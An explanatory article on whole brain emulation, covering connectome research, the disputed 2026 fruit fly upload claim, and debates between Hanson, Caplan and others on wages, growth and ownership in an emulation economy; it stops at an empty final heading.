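# Values and welfare in an economy of whole brain emulations, and whether governance could steer it

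## What a whole brain emulation is and how near it stands

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of the person it belonged to. The term also refers to the technology. Here, "emulation" means the running mind that such a model would produce, which some writers call an "upload" or "em", and "biological humans" means people who have not been emulated. Nobody has yet emulated a human or a mouse. In March 2026 a company announced that it had emulated a fruit fly, but neuroscientists quickly disputed the claim.

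Emulations interest economists and philosophers because they would be software, so anyone with the file of a skilled worker's emulation and enough hardware could run a million copies of her. A small literature dating from 1994 covers what wages such copies would earn, whether they would live well, whether they would still care about what humans care about, and whether law or coordination could change the outcome.

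### Copying a mind without explaining it

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), gave an early outline of the procedure, in which somebody takes a brain apart and records its small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), the state of each unit and the connections between them. With present methods, researchers fix dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and proofreaders correct its errors. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.

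Researchers then need a rule for each kind of unit that computes its next state from its present state and the signals it receives. Once they have these rules, they load the units, states and connections into a computer and run the emulation, with a robotic or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Hanson thought an emulation needed some such connection to the world and would probably go mad or attempt suicide without one. He wrote that the same would probably happen to most of the earlier models that were not quite good enough, such as those that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong.

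Emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how the mind works. Hanson compares it to porting software, which means moving a program to a new machine or language. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it was written in. Likewise, someone who understood neurons and synapses well enough could emulate a contract lawyer's brain without knowing how brains do contract law. Building artificial intelligence is more like writing the program from scratch.

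The comparison assumes that the language is learnable. Hanson reasons that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and that brain states are stable against small disturbances, so a good-enough model of each unit should exist even if it is hard to find. Thirty years later, nobody knows how detailed such a model must be. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list glial cells, hormones, neuropeptides and direct electrical junctions between cells among the details that might matter, and they treat the question as one to settle by experiment.

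Zanichelli and colleagues take their definition from the roadmap for whole brain emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. An emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biophysical detail, whereas a simulation may match them by any means. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Zanichelli and colleagues add their own requirement that a "whole brain" model include at least 90% of the neurons.

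A mind in this form could do several things that biological humans cannot:

- **Copying.** An operator could read out one emulation's state and write it into fresh hardware. The two minds would be identical at that moment and would diverge afterwards. The copy would arrive adult and trained.
- **Saving and pausing.** A stored snapshot, or saved state, could restart a mind after an accident, or years later, or many times over.
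- **Speed.** Faster hardware would mean faster thought. Hanson worked one case through, assuming that a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second and that engineers can build computers out of molecular-scale mechanical parts. A person 7 millimetres tall could then think and move about 260 times faster than usual on roughly 16 watts. (Hanson suggests an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day.) Nobody has built such hardware.
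- **Travel.** An emulation could move over a network as data. It could also be stolen that way, which Hanson expected to make emulations somewhat paranoid about security.
- **Editing.** Whoever can write a brain state can write an altered one. Useful alterations are another matter, since the porting route leaves its users ignorant of what most of the code does.

Copying has the largest economic consequences, beginning with falling wages.

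### The fruit fly

Work on whole brains has gone furthest in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and in the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections, according to the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Two newer maps also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published one in *Nature* on 8 June 2026, covering around 160,000 neurons, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*. The other, a map of a male fly with more than 166,000 neurons, followed in *Cell* on 3 September, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

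A connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons. It omits the exact strength of a synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of the cells on either side, as Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains. Philip Shiu and colleagues, in a 2024 *Nature* paper, filled these gaps in about the simplest way possible. They modelled every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which sums its inputs, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. All neurons got the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* was

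w_ij = g × A_ij,

where A_ij is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, counted as negative if they are inhibitory, and g is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team tuned by trial and error. They then switched on the sugar-sensing neurons and watched the activity spread. It resembled recordings from real flies to a reasonable degree, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, and the model reproduced elements of feeding and grooming. For so crude a model this is a striking result, and it is the best evidence so far that wiring alone carries a good deal of information about function.

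Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is now head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in a virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model updates. Software then reads a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "forward", "turn" or "groom". A real fly has over 1,000 of these neurons. The body then moves, which changes what it senses. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints and existing controllers for walking. Eon also feeds in a published model of the fly's visual system, whose activity the company concedes is "somewhat decorative" at present.

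On 8 March 2026 Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, summed this up on X as "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Outside neuroscientists did not accept the claim. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked crucial details about neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School pointed out that the simulated fly does not fly, and wanted a full specification and an explanation of the "91% behavior accuracy" that Andregg had cited.

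A more damaging objection is that the brain model contributes little to the fly's behavior. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suggested, in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network wired to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington came close to demonstrating this. They attached a simulated worm connectome to a fly body and trained the link between the two with deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the fly walked. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes mappings chosen by hand and walking controllers trained to imitate real flies. On either account, the body supplies the gait, and the video cannot show whether the connectome contributed anything that a short script could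 not.

Shiu himself agreed that the result is not a full copy of a fly. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a valid test would compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's, neuron by neuron, and check whether the model carries an individual fly's memories. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, who also advises Eon, reposted the complaint. The September map prompted new demonstrations in which fly brains apparently played video games, but Mineault's verdict was still that nobody has uploaded a fly.

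### From a mouse to a human

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years.

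The Asimov Press essay now gives a far lower estimate, about five years and $100 million, and credits three advances. Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue up to twentyfold, so that light microscopes can resolve its connections. Protein barcodes from the non-profit E11 Bio stain each neuron a distinct colour. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7 million hours, compared with about 200 million hours for Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years.

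This is a real change, though the new figure is an enthusiast's projection and deserves some caution. It implies about $1.40 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, so Eon's stated aim of emulating a mouse within two years looks very optimistic.

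The human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. An image of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Even at one dollar per neuron, the brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion.

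Engineering may solve the problems of storage and money, but recording a brain at work looks harder. Researchers can map a brain after death, but they must record from living neurons to learn how they behave, and no method has captured more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm, at speeds that usually miss individual spikes. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. In humans, researchers can record only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. They propose learning in small animals how structure determines function, then applying that rule to a map of a large brain, though nobody has such a rule yet.

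The detour also assumes that the brain's physical structure stores what makes someone who they are. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving humans for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in neural connections and their strengths. The respondents have a professional stake in this being true, but few sounded certain.

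Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and they used only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a human brain has. The simulation tested the computers and did not reproduce any person's mind. The Asimov Press essay calls a human emulation likely "in the next few decades", but this is one informed guess, and it depends on an investment that no one has made.

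### Two assumptions

Most of the literature on an emulation economy assumes that emulations would be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a faithful emulation would be conscious on any hardware. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sides with the functionalists and asks what would happen if surgeons replaced a brain one neuron at a time with perfect artificial substitutes. The person's behaviour would never change. Their consciousness would either vanish at a single tiny replacement, fade while they sincerely reported that nothing was different, or stay, and Chalmers finds only the last credible. He assumes that perfect substitutes are possible, and he admits that this shows the alternatives to be strange, not false. He also predicts that most people would be persuaded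 once they had friends with partly artificial brains. If the biological theorists are right, emulations would have no welfare, and there would be no case for caring how emulated workers live. Whether an emulation would be the *same* person as the original is a separate question.

The literature also assumes that emulations arrive before artificial intelligence of equal ability. Hanson's 1994 scenario explicitly supposes that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks there is. In late 2026 that supposition looks wrong, or at least unlikely to hold until emulations arrive. Language models converse, write and program, while researchers have not yet emulated even a fly's brain. Machine learning already does much of the tracing in connectomics, and more capable systems might bring emulation forward, but artificial intelligence would still have come first. The memo *Will whole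 brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats it as an open question whether emulations could arrive in time to reduce the risks of that transition.

If the assumption fails, Hanson's economic forecast loses the most support. It depends on human labour staying valuable, and Hanson himself said that anyone who owned loyal machines of human ability would have hardly any reason to work. Employers with such machines would have little use for emulated lawyers unless the emulations were cheaper. His expectation that workers would remain recognisably human also loses support, because he based it on people understanding little about the brain.

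Other arguments do not depend on the order of arrival. If a worker can be duplicated for the price of hardware, the supply of such workers can grow as fast as factories can build the hardware, and the kinds that copy themselves most readily will become the most common. That reasoning applies to emulations whenever they appear, and to other minds that can be copied. The order also does not affect what anyone would owe to a conscious copy, or whether the law should limit copying. Emulations might also matter for reasons unrelated to wages. The same memo mentions, but does not develop, the ideas that they could take part in a long deliberation about humanity's future and serve as a reference point for human values.

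If emulations are possible and conscious, three main questions remain in dispute. The first is whether emulations who work for a living in a crowded market would have lives worth living. The second is whether they and their descendants would keep anything like human values after copying and competition had selected among them for a long time. The third is whether, if the likely outcomes are bad, ordinary laws and agreements could improve them or whether that would take a single authority with power over the whole world.

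## What copying does to wages, growth and ownership

All three disputes start from a forecast about wages and output. Hanson expects copying to lower wages to roughly the cost of running a worker, while the economy grows faster than ever before. Critics have attacked the growth forecast harder than the wage forecast. Whether biological humans end up rich or destitute depends on who would own the new wealth, which is a separate question.

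### The contract lawyer

Hanson derived the wage forecast in 1994 from the case of an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she is indifferent to having more of herself around. She would keep her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's pay covers some minimum standard of living. She therefore has a lowest income at which she will agree.

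Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and one emulated lawyer is willing to be copied as long as the fee is at least $5. Her copy has the same skills and the same threshold, so it also agrees to be copied, as do its own copies. Each extra lawyer lowers the fee a little, and the copying stops only when the fee reaches $5. Even if 990 out of 1,000 emulated lawyers refuse on principle to copy themselves, the remaining ten can still fill the whole market. More contract lawyers would then be at work than before, but many of the original lawyers would have lost their jobs. A large share of those working would be copies of whichever willing lawyer had the lowest threshold.

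Copies don't need to be given money, because a lender can pay for their hardware and take repayment from their wages if the wage exceeds the threshold by enough. If no emulation knows a trade, investors can lend to one who is willing to learn it.

Hanson added a condition in a footnote that there must be enough willing lawyers that they can't conspire effectively to keep their wages high. He kept the condition in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where he assumes, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, that enough emulations will copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing. Wages then fall to near the full cost of the hardware. He calls this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. Most of the extra pay for being unusually clever or healthy would disappear too,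 because any employer could hire a copy of the best person for the job.

### A formula for the wage

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson broke the wage in each trade into three parts. In symbols,

w = r + T / (N × h) + p,

where r is the cost of renting and running the hardware for an hour of work, T is the cost of training one emulation for the trade, N is the number of copies made from the trained mind, h is the number of hours each copy works, and p is the extra pay needed to draw a second able competitor into the trade.

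Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour, the premium is $0.10 an hour, training costs $1 million, and each copy works 5,000 hours. With 10 copies, training adds $20 to the cost of each hour of work, and the wage is $22.10. With 10,000 copies, training adds 2 cents, and the wage is $2.12, about 94% of which goes on hardware. Even very expensive training therefore hardly affects pay in a large trade.

Speed doesn't change the result much, because Hanson assumes that running a mind twice as fast costs twice as much, so an hour of thought costs the same at any speed. Rest matters more, because a worker who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three hours of hardware time for each hour of work. A short-lived copy, which works for eight hours and then ends, uses only one. If the $2 in the example covers a normal day's rest, a short-lived copy would need about 67 cents. Hanson thinks this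 saving is so large that most emulated workers would be short-lived.

An emulation's subsistence wage covers hardware, energy and bandwidth. Hanson expects a biological human's food and shelter to cost far more. If he is right, biological humans could not live on what their emulated competitors earn.

### How fast the economy could grow

With workers coming out of factories, the labour force would no longer have to wait about twenty years for each new adult. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put this into a standard growth model, which covers any machine that can replace a worker and mentions emulation as one route. Output is

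Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers. The exponents give the weight of each input, and Hanson sets them at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. They add up to less than one, which means that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%.

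While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until another dollar spent on them earns no more than another dollar spent on ordinary computers. From then on, the wage follows the price of computing, which Hanson assumes halves every two years. Labour's weight of 0.25 moves over to computers, because labour is now something that factories make. The steady growth rate is

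g = (a + α × n + γ × d) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth of technology (1% a year), n is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and d is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35%). Before machine workers, this gives 4.3% a year. Afterwards α is 0, γ is 0.27, and growth is 45% a year.

| Case | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machine workers in every job | 18 months |
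| The same, with the weights of the inputs 20% higher | under 6 months |
| Machine workers, but humans keep a fifth of labour's old weight | 27 months |
| Machine workers in every job, with computer prices falling 8% a year | about 5 years |

The last row uses a newer figure in Hanson's formula. According to Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics processors kept improving for longer, so 8% may be too low. Even at 8%, growth would be about 14% a year, three times the old rate. Hanson called his figures conservative because he held the pace of technological progress fixed and assumed diminishing returns. But he also assumed that capital never wears out and that investors can produce any amount of it instantly, which makes growth look easier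 than it is.

The estimate of a doubling time in weeks comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), not from any of these cases. Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial mode will double it every 6.3 years once the transition is complete. Each mode was roughly 140 to 250 times faster than the one before, counting the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

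The precision is misleading. Hanson also fitted a curve with four growth modes since the first humans, and its average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the curve he prefers. By the same reasoning, the four-mode curve puts the next doubling time between two and a half weeks and four years. When he tested both curves using only data up to 1900, the four-mode curve predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, and his preferred curve predicted 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold. The early data are also poor. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, who had built a long-run growth model, doubted that sophisticated mathematics gave much more insight than verbal argument. Hanson himself wrote in *The Great Cycle Rule* that we can't be very sure of such patterns, though he thought it would be crazy to ignore them.

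In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson chose one month as a working estimate of how long an emulation economy would take to double. He supported it with the example of 3D printers. Some can print half of their own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

### Caplan's objection to monthly doubling

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), calls this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks that a printer in a laboratory doesn't face, such as zoning, natural resources and suitable sites. Even the friendliest governments have many regulations, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan also thinks almost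 all fantastic claims are false, so this one needs far better evidence than a printer and a historical pattern. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

One reader, Elias Hakansson, replied at Econlib (2016) that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a site connected to a network, and that monthly doubling of these seems perfectly reasonable. But whether they could double every month is the point in dispute. Monthly doubling for a year means 4,096 times as much of every essential input. If the stock of chips grew that much while electricity supply only doubled, nearly all the chips would sit idle. A defender of monthly doubling would have to identify the slowest essential input, whether power stations, chip factories,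 mines or building permits, and show how quickly a workforce of fast emulations could double it. Fast minds would shorten design and planning more than the time concrete takes to set.

Hanson fairly replies that similar forecasts before the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic, but that doesn't address the bottlenecks. On the present evidence, monthly doubling is a guess. Caplan's ceiling isn't well supported either, because he lists obstacles without estimating how much each would slow growth.

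This argument doesn't undermine the wage forecast, which requires only that the supply of workers grow faster than the demand for them. In Hanson's model, wages fall along with computer prices whether output doubles in 18 months or in five years.

### Wages when computing can replace labour

More recent formal work, prompted by artificial intelligence, supports part of the wage result and conflicts with another part. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which either people or computers can do any kind of work. He assumes that every human task takes a finite amount of computing to reproduce, and that the stock of computing grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output.

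Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if growth can't continue indefinitely without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Computers eventually take on all such work, which might include producing energy. Some "supplementary" work, perhaps arts and crafts or hospitality, may stay with humans. A worker who does the same job as a computer then earns the price of the computing needed to replace her, so if an hour of her work would take 100 units of computing, she earns the price of 100 units. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise computers would replace them. As computing grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

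This closely resembles Hanson's hardware rent, but Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before the technology arrived. He argues that a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without the technology and produce what they used to produce. A competitive economy already uses workers where they add most, so they must add at least that much outside the zone.

Hanson and Restrepo disagree because they make different assumptions about returns to scale. The standard formula in Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows why this matters. If output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour and K is capital, the wage is

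a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

If both exponents are 0.5, multiplying the number of workers by 100 while capital stays fixed cuts the wage to a tenth. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage doesn't change. But if production also needs land, which is in fixed supply, and the exponents are 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land, the same 100-fold growth in workers and capital reduces the wage to about 40% of its old level. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that wages fall only if something other than labour stays scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other finite resources limit output, because workers in the separate zone would have to compete for them. He adds that the total of wages and income from land would still not fall, though a worker who owns no land could still be worse off. Thompson and colleagues call constant returns a strong assumption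 and name rare earth minerals as one likely constraint. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

Even Restrepo's optimistic result gives little reason for optimism about emulations, because it concerns a fixed group of human workers, who don't need computers to stay alive. If an emulation earns the price of the computing that would replace it, and needs that same computing to exist, its whole wage goes to computing. A biological human on the same wage might live well or starve, depending on whether computing for one brain costs more or less than food and rent over the same period.

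### What could hold wages up

Hardware would be scarce at first. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. At those rates, the computers could run between 1,000 and 100,000 emulations if they did nothing else. Hardware rents would be very high. If hardware cost $200 an hour in the earlier example, the wage with 10,000 copies would be $200.12, and biological lawyers could keep their practices. The emulations would gain nothing, because the money would go to whoever owned the hardware. Scarcity would also slow the change. Good emulations would make nearly every skill reproducible at about the same time, so the supply of hardware would set the pace, and in Restrepo's model wages then adjust gradually.

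Reluctance to copy could raise emulations' wages. Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive emulations would now work at subsistence wages, so the lowest wage at which any emulation in a trade would agree to be copied might be well above the cost of hardware. It probably wouldn't stay there, because any capable emulation with a lower threshold could retrain for that trade. If retraining costs $1 million and is spread over 10,000 copies, it adds 2 cents an hour. For wages to stay high, nearly everyone able to learn the work would have to be reluctant, in every country that allows copying. Hanson also expects values to change, with thresholds falling as emulations willing to work for less multiply.

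Copy families might do better by limiting their own numbers. A copy family consists of all the copies descended from one scanned person. In 1994 Hanson compared such a family to a software company, which has to charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover its investment, and he suggested that some families would decide centrally how many copies to make. Suppose that one family supplies all the contract lawyers and charges $10 an hour. A rival family could undercut it, but only after spending $1 million on training, and it may never enter if it expects the price to drop to $2 once both compete. The premium p in Hanson's formula is whatever it takes to overcome this reluctance. Ten cents was an invented figure, and the premium could be large in small trades that take a lot of training. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether Hanson's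 wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. We can't tell from the formula without an estimate of p, which is a serious gap because the answer may decide how much leisure emulations could afford. An agreement among *all* families to limit copying would be much harder to keep, because any one of them could gain by breaking it. Minimum wage laws are similarly hard to enforce when businesses can hide copies or move elsewhere.

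Historically, new machines have mostly raised wages by making other people's work more valuable. In Hanson's growth model, computers also complement every human job they don't take over. But if cheap emulated contract lawyers increase the demand for judges, somebody will copy a judge. Complementary skills protect wages only if no emulation or machine can supply them. Some delay in replacing workers is likely, since people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. He also thought that large copy families might do badly in creative trades because their members think alike. That favours more families, but it doesn't obviously raise anyone's pay.

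Human wages are best protected in services that customers want from a biological human, a preference that would not help emulations. In Hanson's model, human wages rise with output again if such services keep a constant share of spending. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable, and asks whether anyone would insist on an ordinary therapist when a tireless team of the world's best was available. Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement. Both are probably right about some jobs. Hanson also predicted that the rich would keep human servants as status symbols, which would provide a living for some people.

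### Who owns the gains

If output rises sharply while most wages fall, the owners of capital receive most of the income. The wage formula doesn't show who those owners are, because it gives the same wage whether an emulation is a free worker repaying a loan or the property of the firm that paid for its hardware.

Caplan thinks Hanson's scenario is much better for biological humans than Hanson suggests. Hanson calls them marginalised because they would be outnumbered and would live far from the emulations' cities. Caplan replies that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, even if none of them ever ran a company. Biological humans would own everything at the start and could live on the returns. Caplan says they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and that emulations would dominate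 them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

Hanson largely agrees about the wealth. In his growth model, human consumption can rise rapidly if humans keep a fixed share of capital. If $10,000 doubled every month, it would grow to about $41 million in a year. But someone who started the year with nothing would still have nothing, and could no longer earn enough to live on as a human. "Biological humans would be rich" therefore describes their total wealth, or perhaps the average. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets might or might not receive charity from other humans, and that charity from emulations might be an offer to become an emulation. Taxes and transfers could change this distribution, but markets alone would not.

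The investor reaches $41 million only if returns also match the growth of the economy. A broad fund that included emulation companies and their lenders might keep up, if those companies sold shares to the public, but a house in the wrong city or a fixed-rate bond would not. An owner who spends part of the return each year would also fall behind. In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify and suggested letting workers trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, which they would have to do before those wages fell. He also worried that tax laws encourage people to put too much wealth into their homes, and that those who failed to diversify would later ask politicians to fix the mistake.

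Slow growth would hurt small savers most. If output doubled every 18 months, $10,000 in savings would grow to about $15,900 in a year. If annual growth only doubled from Hanson's baseline to 8.6%, which would already amaze Caplan, the same savings would earn $860, a poor substitute for a salary. If Caplan is right about growth and copying still pushes wages down, far fewer people could live on their investments than in the scenario he describes.

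Some of the wealth would go to copy families, each made up of copies of one scanned person. Hanson thought that if scanning a brain remained expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all the jobs. Those families would collect any premium the jobs paid and could invest it.

Finally, biological humans would have to keep what they owned. Caplan points out that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in any human year would be about 40%. That figure assumes around 100 generations a year. At the speed Hanson suggests for a typical office worker, 1,000 times human speed, there would be about 40 generations of 25 years each, and the chance would be about 18%. That is still alarming, but both figures assume that each generation's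 risk is independent of the others. Property often survives for centuries because each generation inherits institutions that it has reasons to keep.

Modern societies don't kill their retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system everybody relies on. Hanson suggests that emulations might spare human property for the same reason, if they used the same courts and banks and still had friends among biological humans. Caplan replies that emulations would soon develop a separate identity, and that humans would contribute nothing to the economy but own most of it. He still doesn't expect emulations to seize human property, but less because of the law than because he thinks people would choose to copy docile, hard-working minds.

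## The case for accepting a competitive emulation economy

Robin Hanson predicts an economy in which most workers earn little more than it costs to run them, and he thinks people would do better to accept it than to try to stop it. He claims far more authority for the prediction than for that judgment. In answers that Caplan published at Econlib (2016), Hanson wrote that his book presents him as an expert on facts, not values.

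In that book, *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies standard results from economics, physics and psychology to one part of life after another. Where these leave a choice, he takes the most likely or simplest option, which usually means competitive markets with light regulation. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves a book, and that this one meets the standard. His forecast describes what would follow if emulations arrived first and nobody did much to steer the result.

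### The society he predicts

Since any employer can copy the best worker available, Hanson expects most emulations to descend from about a thousand scanned people, or perhaps only a few hundred. These people would be as exceptional as Olympic medallists or heads of state, and each one's copies would share a single name, such as "John". Once a thousand such people were competing, he thinks, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A wage of four times this hourly running cost pays for three hours off for every hour of work, while a wage equal to it pays for none. Hanson guesses that emulations would work about 12 hours a day, which implies a wage of roughly twice the running cost. The hours would be long partly because pay is low, and partly because people who love their work and want little else would win most of the jobs.

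Members of a copy family share a temperament and a past, so how one behaves is good evidence of how the others will. Hanson therefore expects families to guard their reputations, accept legal liability for their members and invest in the firms that employ them. Employers would often copy whole teams so they would not have to build a good team twice.

Hanson estimates that a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed. An hour of thought costs the same at any speed, so he bases the figure on job obsolescence and signal delay. If the economy doubles every month, jobs change quickly, but at 1,000 times human speed a hundred-year career fits into about five weeks, so the worker hardly needs to retrain. Signal delay favours slower speeds. At the speed of light, a signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to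 such a worker, short enough for a meeting to feel natural. Much faster emulations would notice the lag across a city. Managers would still run faster than their staff, because a faster boss can coordinate more people.

The need to meet without delay is also why Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few very dense cities, with computers and cooling pipes each filling about half the volume. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he favours sites by the sea and towards the poles, where cooling is easier, and suggests the first city might be in Norway. The physical city would be hot and ugly, but most residents would work and spend their leisure in virtual reality. Hanson expects sunlit spires and green boulevards there, because scenery costs little to run compared with a mind. He expects hardly any artificial characters clever enough to talk to, because they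 would cost too much.

Short-lived copies, many lasting about an hour, would do most of the work. They would not need time to rest, but anything they learned from the task would be lost. Hanson thinks an emulation would ask herself whether she wanted to remember the job, and would not see ending the copy as death. In 1994 he compared the loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Reason's reviewer was unconvinced because he considered each copy a fully aware person with its own identity, and he foresaw serious conflict over ending them.

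Emulations who kept running would do their best work between the ages of 50 and a few hundred, since an employer can train one mind at length and then copy the result. After that, Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. They could then end or retire to a slow speed. Slow retirement is cheap because a retiree at human speed uses a thousandth of a typical worker's hardware, and slowing down doesn't slow the growth of her savings. If her savings doubled every month, she could live indefinitely on an initial sum equal to about six weeks of her new running costs.

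But Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaced it. In that time, an emulation at working speed would experience one or two thousand years, a retiree at human speed a year or two, and a retiree slowed to a hundredth of human speed about a week at most. On this estimate, the slowest retirements, which are the cheapest, would also be the shortest in experienced time. Hanson acknowledges that the lifespans of slow retirees depend mainly on the stability of the civilisation around them.

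### Why Hanson thinks people should accept it

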